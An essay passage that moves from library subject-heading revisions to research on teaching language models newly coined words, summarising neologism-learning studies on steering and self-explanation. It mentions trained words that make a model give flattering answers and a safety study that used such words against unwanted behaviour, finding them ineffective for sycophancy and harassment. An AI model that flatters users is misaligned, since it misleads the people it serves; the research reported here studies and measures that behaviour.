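Replacing "Aliens" with "Noncitizens" changed only the heading's name, and the same books stayed under it. Replacing "Illegal aliens" also changed how documents were grouped. The US Government Publishing Office, which catalogues federal documents, gives examples in *Discontinuing Use of the Subject Headings “Aliens” and “Illegal Aliens”*. A report on illegal employment used to be under "Illegal aliens—Employment". It is now under both "Illegal immigration" and "Foreign workers", which also covers documents about people with work permits. Readers may now come across connections that the old heading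 hid, but someone who wants only material on undocumented workers has to combine two headings to find what used to be under one.

Neither kind of change alters the books themselves. Harvard University's *Harvard Library ends use of subject heading ‘illegal alien’* reports that the library relabelled more than 8,000 items in 2021, but the old phrase can still appear in their titles and text. GPO used the new headings for incoming documents first and left the older records for later. Old headings can also remain as cross-references. For example, a 2025 list from the Library of Congress changes "Afghanistan—Literatures" to "Afghan literature" but keeps the former heading as a cross-reference, which helps readers who still search under it.

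A language model learns mostly from the text of documents, so relabelling a catalogue or a legal index will hardly affect it. If West moved every sale of a sick animal from Sales to Animals, the old opinions would still cite warranty cases. A chatbot already trained on those opinions would not change, and a new one would be trained on much the same prose. The new headings would matter sooner to a program trained on the headings, or to lawyers whose searches depend on them.

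### Coining words for concepts that people and models don't share

Revising a scheme requires somebody to notice what is wrong with it, which is harder when a model has a concept that people lack, or people have one that the model lacks. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, by John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, proposes inventing words for such concepts. New words save long descriptions and also help prevent a common mistake. If researchers find something in a model that resembles sentiment and call it "sentiment", they will tend to assume that it matches the human idea. They are more likely to check if the name is unfamiliar.

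People can sometimes learn a machine's concepts. The proposal cites a 2023 study in which researchers extracted new chess ideas from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that a model with superhuman abilities will have more concepts that people lack. They are replying to the objection that this effort will become unnecessary because human and machine concepts will converge as models improve. Their argument is plausible for chess, but a legal concept is harder to test because its usefulness can't be measured by games won.

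Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way of teaching a model new words. They added one word to the vocabulary of a small Gemma model and froze everything else, so training could change only the new word's embedding. Each training prompt was an ordinary question followed by a request for the kind of answer the new word described, and the example replies all shared a property, such as being short or flattering. Across seven properties, the new words moved the model's behaviour an average of 92% of the way from its usual replies to the examples, ranging from 36% for long answers to 105% for short ones.

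The model could often explain what a word meant without being trained to. To check an explanation, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the word. Explanations closed 83% of the gap on average. But for one word that made the model overuse "like", the word itself closed 103% of the gap and the explanation only 32%, so a fluent explanation can omit most of a word's effect.

Some explanations worked without making sense to people. When the researchers asked the model for synonyms of a word that produced single-sentence answers, it gave "lack". They then asked for "a lack answer" to various questions, and the average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The two models apparently share an association between "lack" and brevity that English speakers don't have.

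Other work confirms that such explanations need checking. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found that models asked to describe a learned prompt sometimes answered with a stock phrase about being a helpful assistant. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) got reliable descriptions in a simple arithmetic test only when the question kept the context in which the model had learned the prompt.

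For properties people can already describe, a new word has little advantage over plain English. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) taught a model one word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. The word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, against 94.8% for a written instruction, and the word for children's answers closed 69.2%, against 85.7%. When they used both words at once, the figures fell to 84.5% and 23.4% respectively. Berthon and colleagues had more success combining words they had trained separately, each for a different skill, so the drop may be due to how Park and colleagues trained theirs.

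Coining a word is better justified when nobody can write the instruction. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested one such case, training a model on a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. The model learned to use the word, whereas giving it a few examples in the prompt generally failed. Researchers have also begun to use trained words in safety work. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) used one to keep unwanted behaviour out of users' reach, which worked for some kinds of behaviour but not for sycophancy or harassment.

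This method would be more useful for interpreting categories a chatbot forms than for teaching it a lawyer's. A lawyer who can collect examples to teach it a word for goods that can suffer, including the mangy dog, has already noticed the distinction and could simply describe it. But if a chatbot sorting disputes grouped together cases that fit no existing heading, researchers could train a word on those cases, ask the model what the word means, and check whether the explanation picks out the same cases.
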